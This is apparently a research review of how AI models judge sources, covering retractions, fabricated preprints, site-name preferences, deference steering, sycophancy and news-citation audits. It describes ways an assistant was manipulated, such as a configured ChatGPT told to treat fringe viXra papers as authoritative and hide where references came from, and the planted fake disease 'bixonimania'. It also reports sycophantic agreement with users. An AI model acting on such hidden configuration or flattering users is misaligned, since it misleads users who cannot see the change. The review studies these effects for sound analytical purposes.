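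The comparison with the median paper exaggerates this preference, because human authors also favour famous papers. Suppose a field has nine papers with 50 citations each and one with 1,000. The median paper has 50 citations, but 1,000 of the 1,450 references, or 69%, point to the famous one, so a typical human reference would too. A fairer comparison would use human reference lists on the same topics. Memory also contributes to the preference, since models are more likely to reproduce a reference correctly if it appeared often in their training text.

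### Retracted papers and preprints

A retracted paper can keep its journal's name and high citation count long after its retraction, so retractions test whether a model responds to new information about a paper or only to its original status. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models without web access about 161 widely discussed retracted papers. The models identified 12% to 18% of them as retracted, although all had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

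The models often replied that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, which suggests that they checked the prompt instead of recalling what they had learned. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, they usually got the details wrong. They wrongly reported a retraction in only 55 of about 49,000 answers based on full papers. Examining the research didn't make up for their poor recall. When Thelwall asked them to look for clear methodological errors, they reported some in most of the published papers, and Gemma 3 27B did so in at least 97% of papers from every journal.

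In an earlier study covered in The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, Thelwall's team asked ChatGPT to assess the quality of retracted or otherwise questionable papers without telling it their status. ChatGPT didn't mention a retraction or formal warning in any of its 6,510 reports, and it gave most of the papers high marks. This test is closer to ordinary use, because someone who already suspects a retraction can look it up.

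Web access helps, but tools that have it still cite retracted papers. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They gave each tool five tasks for each of 15 retracted papers, from giving an overview of the topic to explaining the retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight papers. Three tools marketed to researchers (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) didn't complete all five correctly for any paper. SciSpace's overviews included a retracted paper without a warning for eight of the 15 topics, compared with two for Microsoft Copilot. The researchers suggest that the research tools may rely on databases that update too slowly.

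A model may avoid a retracted paper for reasons unrelated to the retraction. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested chatbots with questions based on 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted work, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek based one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek may have failed to find the papers. A study of 21 chatbots used a stricter design, mixing retracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt with his valid papers and with work by other people called J. Boldt. The chatbots were unreliable and gave different answers to the same prompt, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*.

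The best-known test of deference to preprints, papers posted online before peer review, used an invented eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström's team at the University of Gothenburg published two blog posts and two preprints about it. The name given for the lead author meant "lying loser", and one paper stated that it was made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April, Copilot and Gemini were describing the condition as real and ChatGPT was discussing whether users had it. Some scientists also cited the preprints.

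These models are old, and the test had no comparison group. The blog posts alone might have been enough, especially because no other source contradicted them. Researchers would have to present the same unfamiliar finding as a preprint, as a paper in a predatory journal (one that publishes almost anything for a fee), and as properly reviewed work to find out whether models distinguish between them. *Use of large language models to identify pseudo‐information* (Schmitz, 2025) tested a related skill by asking four assistants to find the errors in one flawed open-access article. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet initially identified most of them, but ChatGPT-4o did not repeat this result.

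### Weighing a body of evidence

Models usually reproduce the scientific consensus on well-known topics, but this doesn't show that they have weighed the evidence. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, attribute this agreement to the dominance of mainstream science in the text that models learn from. They then showed how easily someone can override this tendency. They configured two versions of ChatGPT, both running on GPT-5.1, and gave each ten papers from viXra, a website for research outside the mainstream. One version covered gravitational waves, and the other covered the fine-structure constant, a number of about 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism and that no accepted theory predicts.

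Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On the fine-structure constant, ordinary ChatGPT received marks from 6 to 10, while the version with the viXra papers received 0 or 1 on every question. One of its answers explained that the constant could follow from the best way to pack spheres. Selecting each set of papers took about ten hours. A user could not have seen that anyone had changed the assistant.

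However, the researchers had also instructed the model to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led back to viXra. They didn't test the model with the papers but without these instructions, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.1 would have trusted viXra on its own. It does show that whoever configures an assistant can decide what it treats as authoritative, even against a large body of converging evidence.

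*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) tested more directly how models weigh evidence. In a systematic review, experts gather the studies on a question and give more weight to the better ones. The researchers gave models the same studies and compared their conclusions with the experts'. Unlike the experts, every model lacked scepticism towards low-quality findings. Larger models did not consistently do better, reasoning did not necessarily help, and additional training on medical knowledge reduced accuracy. A model that gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones can reach the wrong conclusion even if every paper is genuine and from a respected journal.

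## Experiments on where source preferences come from

Swapping source labels shows that a name can change a model's choice, but not why the model favours that name. The preference could come from pretraining or from later training on judgments of which answers are better. The model could also be using the name to guess at information missing from the text. The most thorough experiments on these explanations concern shopping, hotels and scientific papers rather than news.

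### Measuring preference in live searches

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, search the web in response to 4,822 requests for products, hotels or papers with specific features. Each search returned up to ten results, each with a title, an extract and a web address. The models could select any number of results but couldn't open the pages.

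A language model might often select Amazon's products because they fit the requests better or because they appear higher on the list. To rule out differences in fit, the researchers had another language model judge which requirements each result met, without seeing the site's name. It agreed with human judges about as often as those judges agreed with one another. The researchers then paired results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements of the same request.

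To rule out the effect of position, the researchers showed each list repeatedly, moving every result along one place each time, until each result had appeared once in every position. They could then check whether a model selected the Walmart lamp in third place and whether it selected the eBay lamp in third place. If the model selected both or neither, the comparison was a tie.

Sites also face different competitors, so the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for rating players from their matches. It gives each site a strength *w*. When sites A and B meet, the chances that the agent selects only A, selects only B, or produces a tie are in the proportions *w*(A) : *w*(B) : ν√(*w*(A) × *w*(B)), where ν reflects how common ties are. An average site has a strength of 1. A site's preference score is its predicted lead in selection rate over an average site:

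Score = (*w* − 1) / (*w* + 1 + ν√*w*)

Suppose a site has a strength of 4 and ν is 5. The proportions are 4 : 1 : 10, so the agent selects only this site's result 4 times in 15 and only the average site's result once in 15. The score is the difference, 3/15, or +20 percentage points. Against a competitor with a strength of 2, the site would lead by about 10 points. A raw count would therefore underrate a site that mostly met strong competitors.

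All 12 models significantly preferred some sites and avoided others in every type of search.

| Search | Site | Scores across the 12 models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Walmart | +11 to +25 |
| Products | Amazon | −6 to +27 |
| Products | Reddit | −37 to −13 |
| Hotels | Booking.com | +6 to +21 |
| Hotels | Expedia | −21 to −3 |
| Papers | arXiv | +16 to +34 |
| Papers | US National Institutes of Health | +2 to +21 |
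| Papers | ScienceDirect | −1 to +18 |
| Papers | Medium | −26 to −5 |

The models largely agreed on which sites to prefer, even among sites of the same type. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two significantly favoured Target, another general retailer. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences.

Every model scored arXiv, which hosts preprints, higher than ScienceDirect, which hosts peer-reviewed journals, so the models were not simply favouring peer review. But the sample requests that Song and colleagues print are about machine learning, where researchers routinely post their work on arXiv. Most models scored the ACL Anthology, which holds peer-reviewed papers in computational linguistics, higher than arXiv. These scores fit the earlier evidence that models adjust their preferences to the field.

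### When a worse result wins

The researchers next paired results that met the same requirements, except that the better result met one more. They counted only comparisons in which a model selected exactly one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the worse result won 68% of the time at the median. In the reverse case it won 2% of the time, and between two neutral sites it won 19% of the time.

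Some of these choices were probably sensible. In product searches, most models avoided YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit and Instagram, among other sites. A video about a lamp can meet every requirement listed in a request without offering the lamp for sale. Avoidance also had a larger effect than preference, since most models made more of these choices when a neutral site competed with an avoided site than when it competed with a preferred one.

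To isolate the effect of names and web addresses, the researchers hid both from eleven of the models. Restoring them raised the scores of preferred sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of the eleven models, the address alone produced over 80% of this change.

They also swapped the addresses of two results that met the same requirements and made the model choose one. Showing a preferred site's address instead of an avoided site's raised a result's selection rate by 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 9 to 21 for papers and 3 to 24 for hotels, though three of the hotel differences were not statistically significant. As in the news experiments, forcing a choice can make a slight preference look large. A model may also reasonably infer from a YouTube address that the page is a video.

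### Creating and removing a preference through training

Sites whose results met more requirements on average also tended to have higher preference scores. Among the 20 most frequent sites, the correlation was between 0.60 and 0.78, depending on the type of search. Song and colleagues suspected that models had learned during training that some sites usually have better products, and then used the site's name as a shortcut. They tested whether training could produce such a shortcut in Qwen3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Tulu 3 8B:

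1. They collected 5,000 pairs of products. In each pair, one product met exactly one more of the user's requirements than the other.
2. They removed the real site names and added invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis. Kelto labelled the better product in 50%, 80% or 20% of the pairs, depending on the version of the experiment.
3. They trained the models with direct preference optimisation. This method shows a model a good and a bad response to the same prompt, and adjusts it to make the good response more likely relative to the bad one. The good response always selected the product that met more requirements, whatever its label.
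4. They tested the models on 1,000 new pairs in which both products met the same requirements. Each product appeared under both names and in both positions.

The researchers repeated the experiment with two other pairs of invented names, and then with Amazon against eBay, Etsy and AliExpress. The table shows how often the models chose the target site when the products were equal.

| Target site | Before training | Labels the better product in 50% of pairs | In 80% | In 20% |
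|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented site | about 50% | 49.4–51.0% | 70.1–75.1% | 24.5–28.5% |
| Amazon | 53.7–62.7% | 49.7–51.9% | 78.0–82.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

The models in this experiment learned to favour the name Kelto, although no one involved had a bias towards it and the training rewarded only better products. Fair feedback can therefore create a source preference if one source more often has the better item.

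The shortcut is partly justified because Kelto's label did predict the better product. It becomes harmful if the model keeps relying on the name after the site gets worse, or when a competitor's product is clearly better. Song and colleagues tested the trained models only on equal products, so their results don't show how often this training would make a model choose a worse one.

Training on balanced examples removed the existing preference for Amazon. Like the fine-tuning that reduced the repetition effect, it changed the model instead of relying on a prompt. But it also teaches a model that a source's name carries no information, which would be a mistake for news if one outlet is more accurate than another.

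### Guessing what the text leaves out

A model can also use a source's name to infer missing information. One user wanted a children's clothing item for under $50, and neither result gave a price. The model chose the Walmart result, citing "typical Walmart pricing".

Song and colleagues tested whether missing price information explains the preference, using five models that chose between a preferred and an avoided retailer. Without any intervention, the models chose the preferred retailer 69% to 96% of the time. Adding the same acceptable price to both products lowered this rate in every model. Tulu 3 8B's rate fell from 87.6% to 59.3%, while Qwen3.5 27B's fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%. The missing price therefore explains much of Tulu's preference but little of Qwen's.

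Telling the model that a site's address had no relation to the product's price changed the rate by at most 1.3 points in either direction. Telling it that the retailer it avoided was usually cheap lowered the rate by 7 to 23 points. But the second instruction works by adding an opposite assumption, which may be false, and whoever writes it has to know which retailer the model avoids.

A newspaper can't establish that its report is accurate just by adding a line to it, whereas a shop can add a price to its listing. The newspaper can link to the documents behind the report, which would give a model something to assess besides the newspaper's name.

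### Removing deference inside a model

Kumar and Chopra found that a note citing a "verified source" made models abandon many correct trivia answers, and they looked inside open models for the cause of this deference. As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers called activations. Just as two numbers can mark a point on a page, a list of thousands can mark a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A consistent difference between the activations for two kinds of prompt is a direction in that space.

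To find the source direction, Kumar and Chopra gave a model the same questions with and without a note in which a verified source endorsed a wrong answer. They averaged the activations for each version, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to a length of 1. They found a user direction the same way, with a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer.

To remove a direction *v* from activations *h*, they calculated

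*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

The product *h* · *v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the product is 3 and the new activations are (0, 4). The model then continues its calculation from these activations, with the prompt unchanged. The table shows how removal changed agreement with wrong answers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with the source | Agreement with the user |
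|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the source direction apparently erased much of the signal that a trusted source had endorsed the answer, so the models returned to what they already knew. To test the reverse, the researchers fitted a similar direction from endorsements of both right and wrong answers and added it to prompts that mentioned no source. At the strongest settings they tried, this turned 16% to 59% of correct answers into wrong ones in four of the five open models. A neutral factual note did so in at most 2.9% of cases. The direction is therefore one cause of the deference.

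Kumar and Chopra take these results as evidence that deferring to a source and agreeing with a user are different behaviours. The separation is clearest in GPT-OSS. In OLMo 3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did.

The two directions also point almost the same way, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents the fact that someone endorsed the answer, and a small remainder represents who did. To test this, they isolated a part of the activations that differed between sources and users. Shifting that part towards the user without changing the text closed 55% to 61% of the gap between agreement with sources and agreement with users.

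The method failed in two of the five open models. In OLMo 2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona reduced deference to sources as much as removing the source direction. Gemma 4 deferred to sources, but none of the directions the researchers tried reliably controlled this deference.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the one model that didn't defer to the note, changed only 0.6% of its correct answers. The researchers could extract a usable answer from only about 77% of its responses, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference from the other models. Google doesn't publish the model's weights, so the researchers couldn't examine why it behaved differently.

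### Deference and useful correction

A model altered to reject wrong sources may also reject correct ones. Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether their altered models still accepted correct information from good sources. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this after reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they set to zero 1,000 of the billions of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, choosing those whose removal would reduce agreement with mistaken users. The altered models also became less likely to correct their own errors when a reliable source gave the right answer.

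When the researchers selected the weights again using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third were the same. When they used new examples of sycophancy, 70% to 85% were the same. Shapira and colleagues emphasise what sycophancy and deference to reliable sources have in common, and Kumar and Chopra emphasise the differences, but both results fit the two behaviours having partly overlapping mechanisms.

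The same trade-off appears in newer models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, although half of the suggestions were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low rate of following wrong sources could likewise reflect either good judgment or a general reluctance to change its answers.

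Shapira and colleagues also told Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 how often a source had been right before, and the models followed sources with better records more often. When a user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source than with the user. Models can therefore respond to a track record when the prompt supplies one, but with real outlets they usually have only the name.

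### From products to newspapers

Neither Song and colleagues nor Kumar and Chopra tested political outlets or examined any developer's real training data. The closest experiment on a model's internals that involves news is by Liao and Cao, who swapped outlets' names on images of non-political articles. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, they copied activations from a run with one outlet's name into a run with another's. Copying had almost no effect in the first 60% of the model's 28 layers, then began to change the credibility judgment at layer 19. The model's preference between outlets therefore affected its answer fairly late in processing.

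Liao and Cao also wrote well-sourced and poorly sourced versions of each article. The outlet's reputation affected the model's judgment about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing did. They call this a failure, because the model could recognise good sourcing when asked about it directly. But the main question was whether this was a credible news *source*, and an outlet's reputation is better evidence about that than a single article. A one-sentence instruction to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect of reputation by 89%, far more than the similar instruction in Khan and colleagues' news experiment.

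Some evidence suggests that models can learn a source's reliability from training text. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes an experiment in which two invented sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, made conflicting claims about how various chatbots behave. Other training examples showed the chatbots' behaviour, which matched one source more often than the other. The models learned to give the more reliable source's answers. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) studied a similar effect in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), both results could arise because a model infers how reliable a source is from how well its claims fit the other training examples.

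If large-scale training works the same way, a model would trust the outlets that agree with most of its training text. That is a reasonable guide when most of the text is right, but on a disputed political question the model could treat an outlet as unreliable for holding a less common view. This remains a hypothesis. Liao and Cao attribute the much weaker preferences of another model of the same size to its training text, but the two models also differ in design. Khan and colleagues found that document counts didn't explain the outlet rankings, but they had to use public text collections because the models' training data was secret.

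Source preferences could also come from human raters, since developers train models on people's choices between answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 such choices by 102 researchers, who compared answers to scientific questions. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of an answer's citations raised its chance of being chosen by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in their number lowered it by 3.5. *Search Arena* (2025), however, found that users of search assistants preferred answers with more citations. Developers often use language models as raters too, and the four that Hou and colleagues tested gave variety roughly three to four times as much weight as the 102 researchers did. These results show that raters respond to citations, but don't show that they favour particular newspapers.

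The training experiment with Kelto suggests how developers could give a model source preferences without intending to. If answers that cite Reuters win more often because they are more accurate, training may reward citing Reuters as well as being accurate. Researchers could test this by counting how often each outlet appears in the winning and losing answers of a real training set, balancing those counts, retraining the model, and checking whether its preferences shrink. They could use public data, since the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo and Tulu models.

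## Audits of the sources deployed assistants cite

Auditors count the sources that deployed assistants cite. The counts describe what people actually see, but they combine the model's preferences with the effects of how users word their questions and which documents the search tool returns, whereas in an experiment researchers choose the documents the model reads.

### Citations in real conversations

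Yang analysed 366,087 citations from AI Search Arena, a website where people ask two AI search systems the same question and can vote for the better answer. The citations came from 24,069 conversations held between March and May 2025 with twelve models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Only 9.0% of the citations went to news sites. Most questions were about topics such as technology, sport and entertainment, so the results may not hold for political questions.

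| News citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| To left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| To centre outlets | 85.2% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| To right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| To high-quality outlets, where rated | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| To the 20 most cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Yang's text gives the centre shares of Google and Perplexity the other way round, but only the order used here makes each company's three shares add up to about 100%.

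The Gini index measures how unequally the citations are spread. If *U* outlets receive *x*₁, *x*₂, … citations, with an average of *x̄*, it is

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*U*²*x̄*)

The index *G* is 0 when all outlets receive equal shares of citations and close to 1 when a few receive nearly all of them. If three outlets have one citation each and a fourth has seven, *G* is 36/80, or 0.45. OpenAI's models had the most concentrated news citations, with 22.8% going to Reuters and 12.2% to the Associated Press. Perplexity's models had a higher index than Google's, even though their top 20 outlets received a smaller share. This is because Perplexity's models cited 1,430 different news sites, many only once or twice, while Google's cited 881.

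"High quality" is a lenient label here. The cutoff is 0.5 on the merged list of expert ratings, where Fox News scores 0.53. About a fifth of the news citations were to outlets without a rating.

In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets had a statistically significant effect on which answer won, while longer answers won more often. The evidence is weak for right-leaning outlets, which were so rare that few users can have compared an answer that cited them with one that didn't. The result also can't distinguish users who were content with the sources from users who never looked at them.

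### Left-leaning compared with what?

Yang calls the pattern a pronounced liberal bias. That verdict depends on how often an unbiased assistant would have cited right-leaning outlets. Suppose these outlets make up 25% of all outlets, 10% of reliable outlets, 30% of what the public reads, and 4% of the pages that the search tool returned. An assistant that gives them 4% of its citations adds no skew to the search results, but it cites them far less than their share of all outlets, reliable outlets or public readership would suggest.

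Each baseline suits a different complaint. Counting all outlets gives a two-person website the same weight as a national newspaper, and anyone can change the count by launching more sites. Readership is the right baseline for someone who wants assistants to reflect the sources the public uses, but popular outlets aren't necessarily accurate. The share among reliable outlets makes more sense for a user who only wants a correct answer, although conservatives dispute the ratings that would define which outlets are reliable. The search results are the best baseline for isolating the model's own choices. But an assistant can match them perfectly and still lean left if the search engine does, and Yang cites several earlier audits in which Google's results leaned left.

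The leaning scores are a separate problem because they are based on which American voters shared each site on Twitter, so even foreign outlets are classified by which Americans shared them. Spain's *El País*, France's *Le Monde* and the Russian business site RBC all count as left-leaning. Together they received 3.9% of the OpenAI models' news citations, more than a quarter of those models' citations to left-leaning outlets. The scores also place the *New York Times*, CNN and the *Guardian* in the centre, which few conservatives would accept.

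The midpoint also matters, because a site gets a score of about −0.16 when both parties share it in proportion to their overall activity. Adjusting for this would move the cutoffs from −0.33 and +0.33 to about −0.47 and +0.19. Some left-leaning outlets would become centrist, and some centrist outlets, including the Oklahoma City station at +0.297, would become right-leaning. The right-leaning share would rise, but nobody has published by how much.

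### Comparisons with conventional search

An audit from the same spring used Google News as its baseline and had very different results. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash every day for a week for the ten latest articles on 24 topics, including the Gaza war and American tariffs. They used Media Bias/Fact Check to rate the outlets' political leanings. GPT-4o mini and Claude returned significantly more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, and Gemini returned slightly more left-leaning ones.

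This doesn't contradict Yang. OpenAI's models can cite almost no right-leaning outlets and still lean less to the left than Google News. Yang also describes an earlier audit of over 80,000 queries in 11 countries, in which a search tool built on GPT-4o leaned slightly less to the left than Google News but returned more low-quality sources. ChatGPT can therefore be accurately described as favouring the left or as correcting Google's lean, depending on the audit.

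The shift in Claude's results may reflect a preference for primary sources rather than for conservative journalism. Claude often replaced newspapers with official and advocacy sites, including whitehouse.gov, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch. Minici and colleagues suspect that it was favoring primary sources. In May 2025, whitehouse.gov gave the Trump administration's account of events, so returning its pages could make Claude appear to lean right.

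The choice of ratings also affected the results for reliability. According to Media Bias/Fact Check, GPT-4o mini's outlets were more factual than those on Google News, Claude's were slightly less factual, and Gemini's were about the same. According to a list that Wikipedia's editors maintain, all three models returned more reliable outlets than Google News did.

The models also drew on fewer outlets. Google News returned an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic over the week, against 15.2 for Gemini, 13.1 for Claude and 11.1 for GPT-4o mini, though the difference between Gemini and Google News was not statistically significant. Telling the models the reader's age, sex, wealth and politics changed none of these results. In Yang and Menczer's ratings study, a sentence about politics had reversed the lean, but it assigned an identity to the model rather than to its user.

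In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared Google and Bing with six AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. They used 55,936 queries, mostly trending searches and related questions, in the summer of 2025. The AI tools cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the search engines listed 10.3 on their first page. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its answers.

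Of all the websites in the results, 38% appeared in both kinds of search and 37% only in AI search. When an AI tool cited a site that a search engine had also listed, that site was disproportionately likely to be the top result, which accounted for 23% of the matches with Bing and 15% of those with Google. AI citations were also spread more evenly across websites than search results were, the opposite of what Minici and colleagues found for GPT-4o mini. The tasks probably explain the difference, because requests for the latest news lead to a small set of large newsrooms, while questions about celebrities and sports lead to a much wider range of sites.

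Zhang and colleagues found that, by Media Bias/Fact Check's scores, all eight services leaned left on average and the AI tools were no more neutral than the search engines. Their credibility result is harder to interpret. Wikipedia made up about a third of the sites they could score, and it scored only −0.9 on their scale from −10 to +10. Gemini received the lowest credibility score largely because 41% of its scored citations went to Wikipedia. Someone who trusts Wikipedia more than Media Bias/Fact Check does would rank the tools differently.

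They also report that Grok was the least neutral, because the political scores of its sources averaged exactly zero in only 16% of answers. This is a poor measure of neutrality, because an answer that cites one far-left site and one equally far-right site counts as neutral, while one that cites a single newspaper slightly off centre does not.

### One question about 35 Senate races

The most detailed audit of current models covers the American midterm elections of November 2026. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races on each of the last 18 days before the vote. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, an average of about five per model, race and day. Because every model received the same question, differences in what users ask can't explain why the models cited different sources.

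The models differed widely in the sources they cited. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' own campaign sites. Over half of Claude's went to news and most of the rest to Wikipedia and polls, and it almost never cited a government or campaign site. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

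The models searched for different things, which affected the sources they found. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and concentrated on positions. Searches for polls turn up news stories, while searches for positions turn up the candidates' own websites. GPT's reliance on campaign sites may therefore reflect what it treats as useful to voters more than how reliable it rates politicians as sources.

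The models also differed in which news outlet they cited most, which was the Associated Press for GPT, the public broadcaster PBS for Gemini, the *New York Times* for Grok, and Yahoo for Claude. Yahoo republishes other companies' journalism, so articles counted under its website may come from outlets of any political leaning.

Most pairs of models had less than 10% of their sources in common on the same question and day. Some of that difference is probably ordinary variation within each model rather than disagreement about which sources to trust, because ChatGPT's own citations overlapped by only 15% between the two runs in *What Drives AI Citations?*. However, the studies used different questions and may have measured overlap differently.

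The question can change the mix of sources an assistant cites. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports an audit of 151,872 answers about 63 close races, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Overall, local and regional news received 17% of the citations, national news 10.8%, social media 6% and campaign sites 4.6%. When the auditors asked about popular lines of attack on Democratic candidates, the share for reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%, local news rose to 31%, and partisan outlets reached 8.3%. The auditors attribute this shift to the questions rather than to differences between the assistants. They didn't ask about attacks on Republicans, so the audit can't show whether assistants rely on partisan outlets equally for both parties.

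### Preference, ranking and access

Auditors who see only the citations can't tell whether a model passed over an outlet, never received its pages, or couldn't open them. With a log of the search results, they can separate the model's choices from what the search tool returned. For example, if the tool returns 240 pages from left-leaning outlets and 60 from right-leaning ones, and the assistant cites 36 of the left-leaning pages and 6 of the right-leaning ones, the citations favour the left by 6 to 1. But the search results already favoured it by 4 to 1. The model cited 15% of the left-leaning pages and 10% of the right-leaning ones, a ratio of 1.5, which multiplied by 4 gives the full skew. The model might have cited left-leaning pages at a higher rate because they were better or more relevant, so experiments with swapped outlet names are still necessary.

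Some evidence suggests that the sources a search returns affect citations more than the model's choice among them does. In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) collected 3,861 answers about American and Japanese political parties from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When answers cited few primary sources, the search results also tended to contain few. They conclude that the search step, including the queries the model writes, has the larger effect. This fits the experiment by Dai and colleagues, in which models choosing between two supplied articles leaned left by only a few points.

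Assistants that share a search engine can still cite different sources. Zhang and colleagues found that three Google products (its search engine, AI Mode and Gemini) differed in at least 30% of their websites.

Publishers also control access to their work by putting it behind a paywall, blocking the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) of particular AI companies, or selling a company the right to use it. Yang's list of the outlets that OpenAI's models cited most is the clearest sign that such deals matter. The top ten were Reuters, the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, Axios, *Time*, *El País*, the Spanish sports paper *AS*, *The Atlantic*, TechRadar and *Le Monde*. OpenAI had announced partnerships with the publishers of all ten by then. These outlets received 61% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, but at most about 12% of those from Google's or Perplexity's models.

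Part of that gap is unavoidable, since the ten outlets that one company's models cite most will be cited less by other companies' models. OpenAI may also have sought deals with outlets that its models would have cited anyway. A deal doesn't guarantee citations, either. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post*, also had a deal, but neither newspaper was in the top 20. The *Guardian* announced its partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, and three months later GPT-4o mini still returned it less prominently than Google News did. A better test would track an outlet's citations before and after a deal begins and compare them with those of similar outlets without one.

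The evidence on blocked crawlers is more limited. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 and blocks its crawler. In Yang's data, the newspaper was missing from the OpenAI models' top 20 but received 1.7% of the Perplexity models' news citations. By the 2026 elections, it was the outlet Grok cited most. Either the block or a difference in how the models select sources could explain this pattern.

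The *Financial Times* has a paywall and still came third for OpenAI's models with 7.0%, so paywalls are not decisive. A licence presumably lets a model read what ordinary visitors can't. Without a licence, a model can use a free copy instead of the original, which may be one reason Claude uses Yahoo.

These restrictions can change an assistant's apparent politics without any change in the model. All three models that Minici and colleagues tested gave less prominence than Google News did to the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, both of which Media Bias/Fact Check places left of centre. If legal disputes or technical blocks excluded those two newspapers, the remaining sources would be further right on average, and an auditor would record a rightward lean.

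### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

A partisan site that presents itself as a local newspaper can gain the credibility presumed of local newspapers in general. Models have reason to trust local newspapers as a category, and Schuster and colleagues found that most models favoured even invented ones over individuals.

NewsGuard tested how often chatbots cite partisan sites that resemble local news outlets and published the results in *Politico Magazine* in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. According to the *Politico Magazine* article, as quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), voters are receiving "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news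 summaries".

NewsGuard sells reliability labels, and in May 2026 it announced that its ratings had begun to appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses. It therefore profits from evidence that chatbots need such labels, which is a reason for an independent group to repeat the audit. However, anyone can check whether an answer cites a particular site and whether it mentions the site's politics.

The 48.2% also doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter these sites. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says that its audits deliberately focus on high-stakes situations that malicious actors already try to exploit. An audit that concentrates on races with many such sites will find more of them than one that covers every race.

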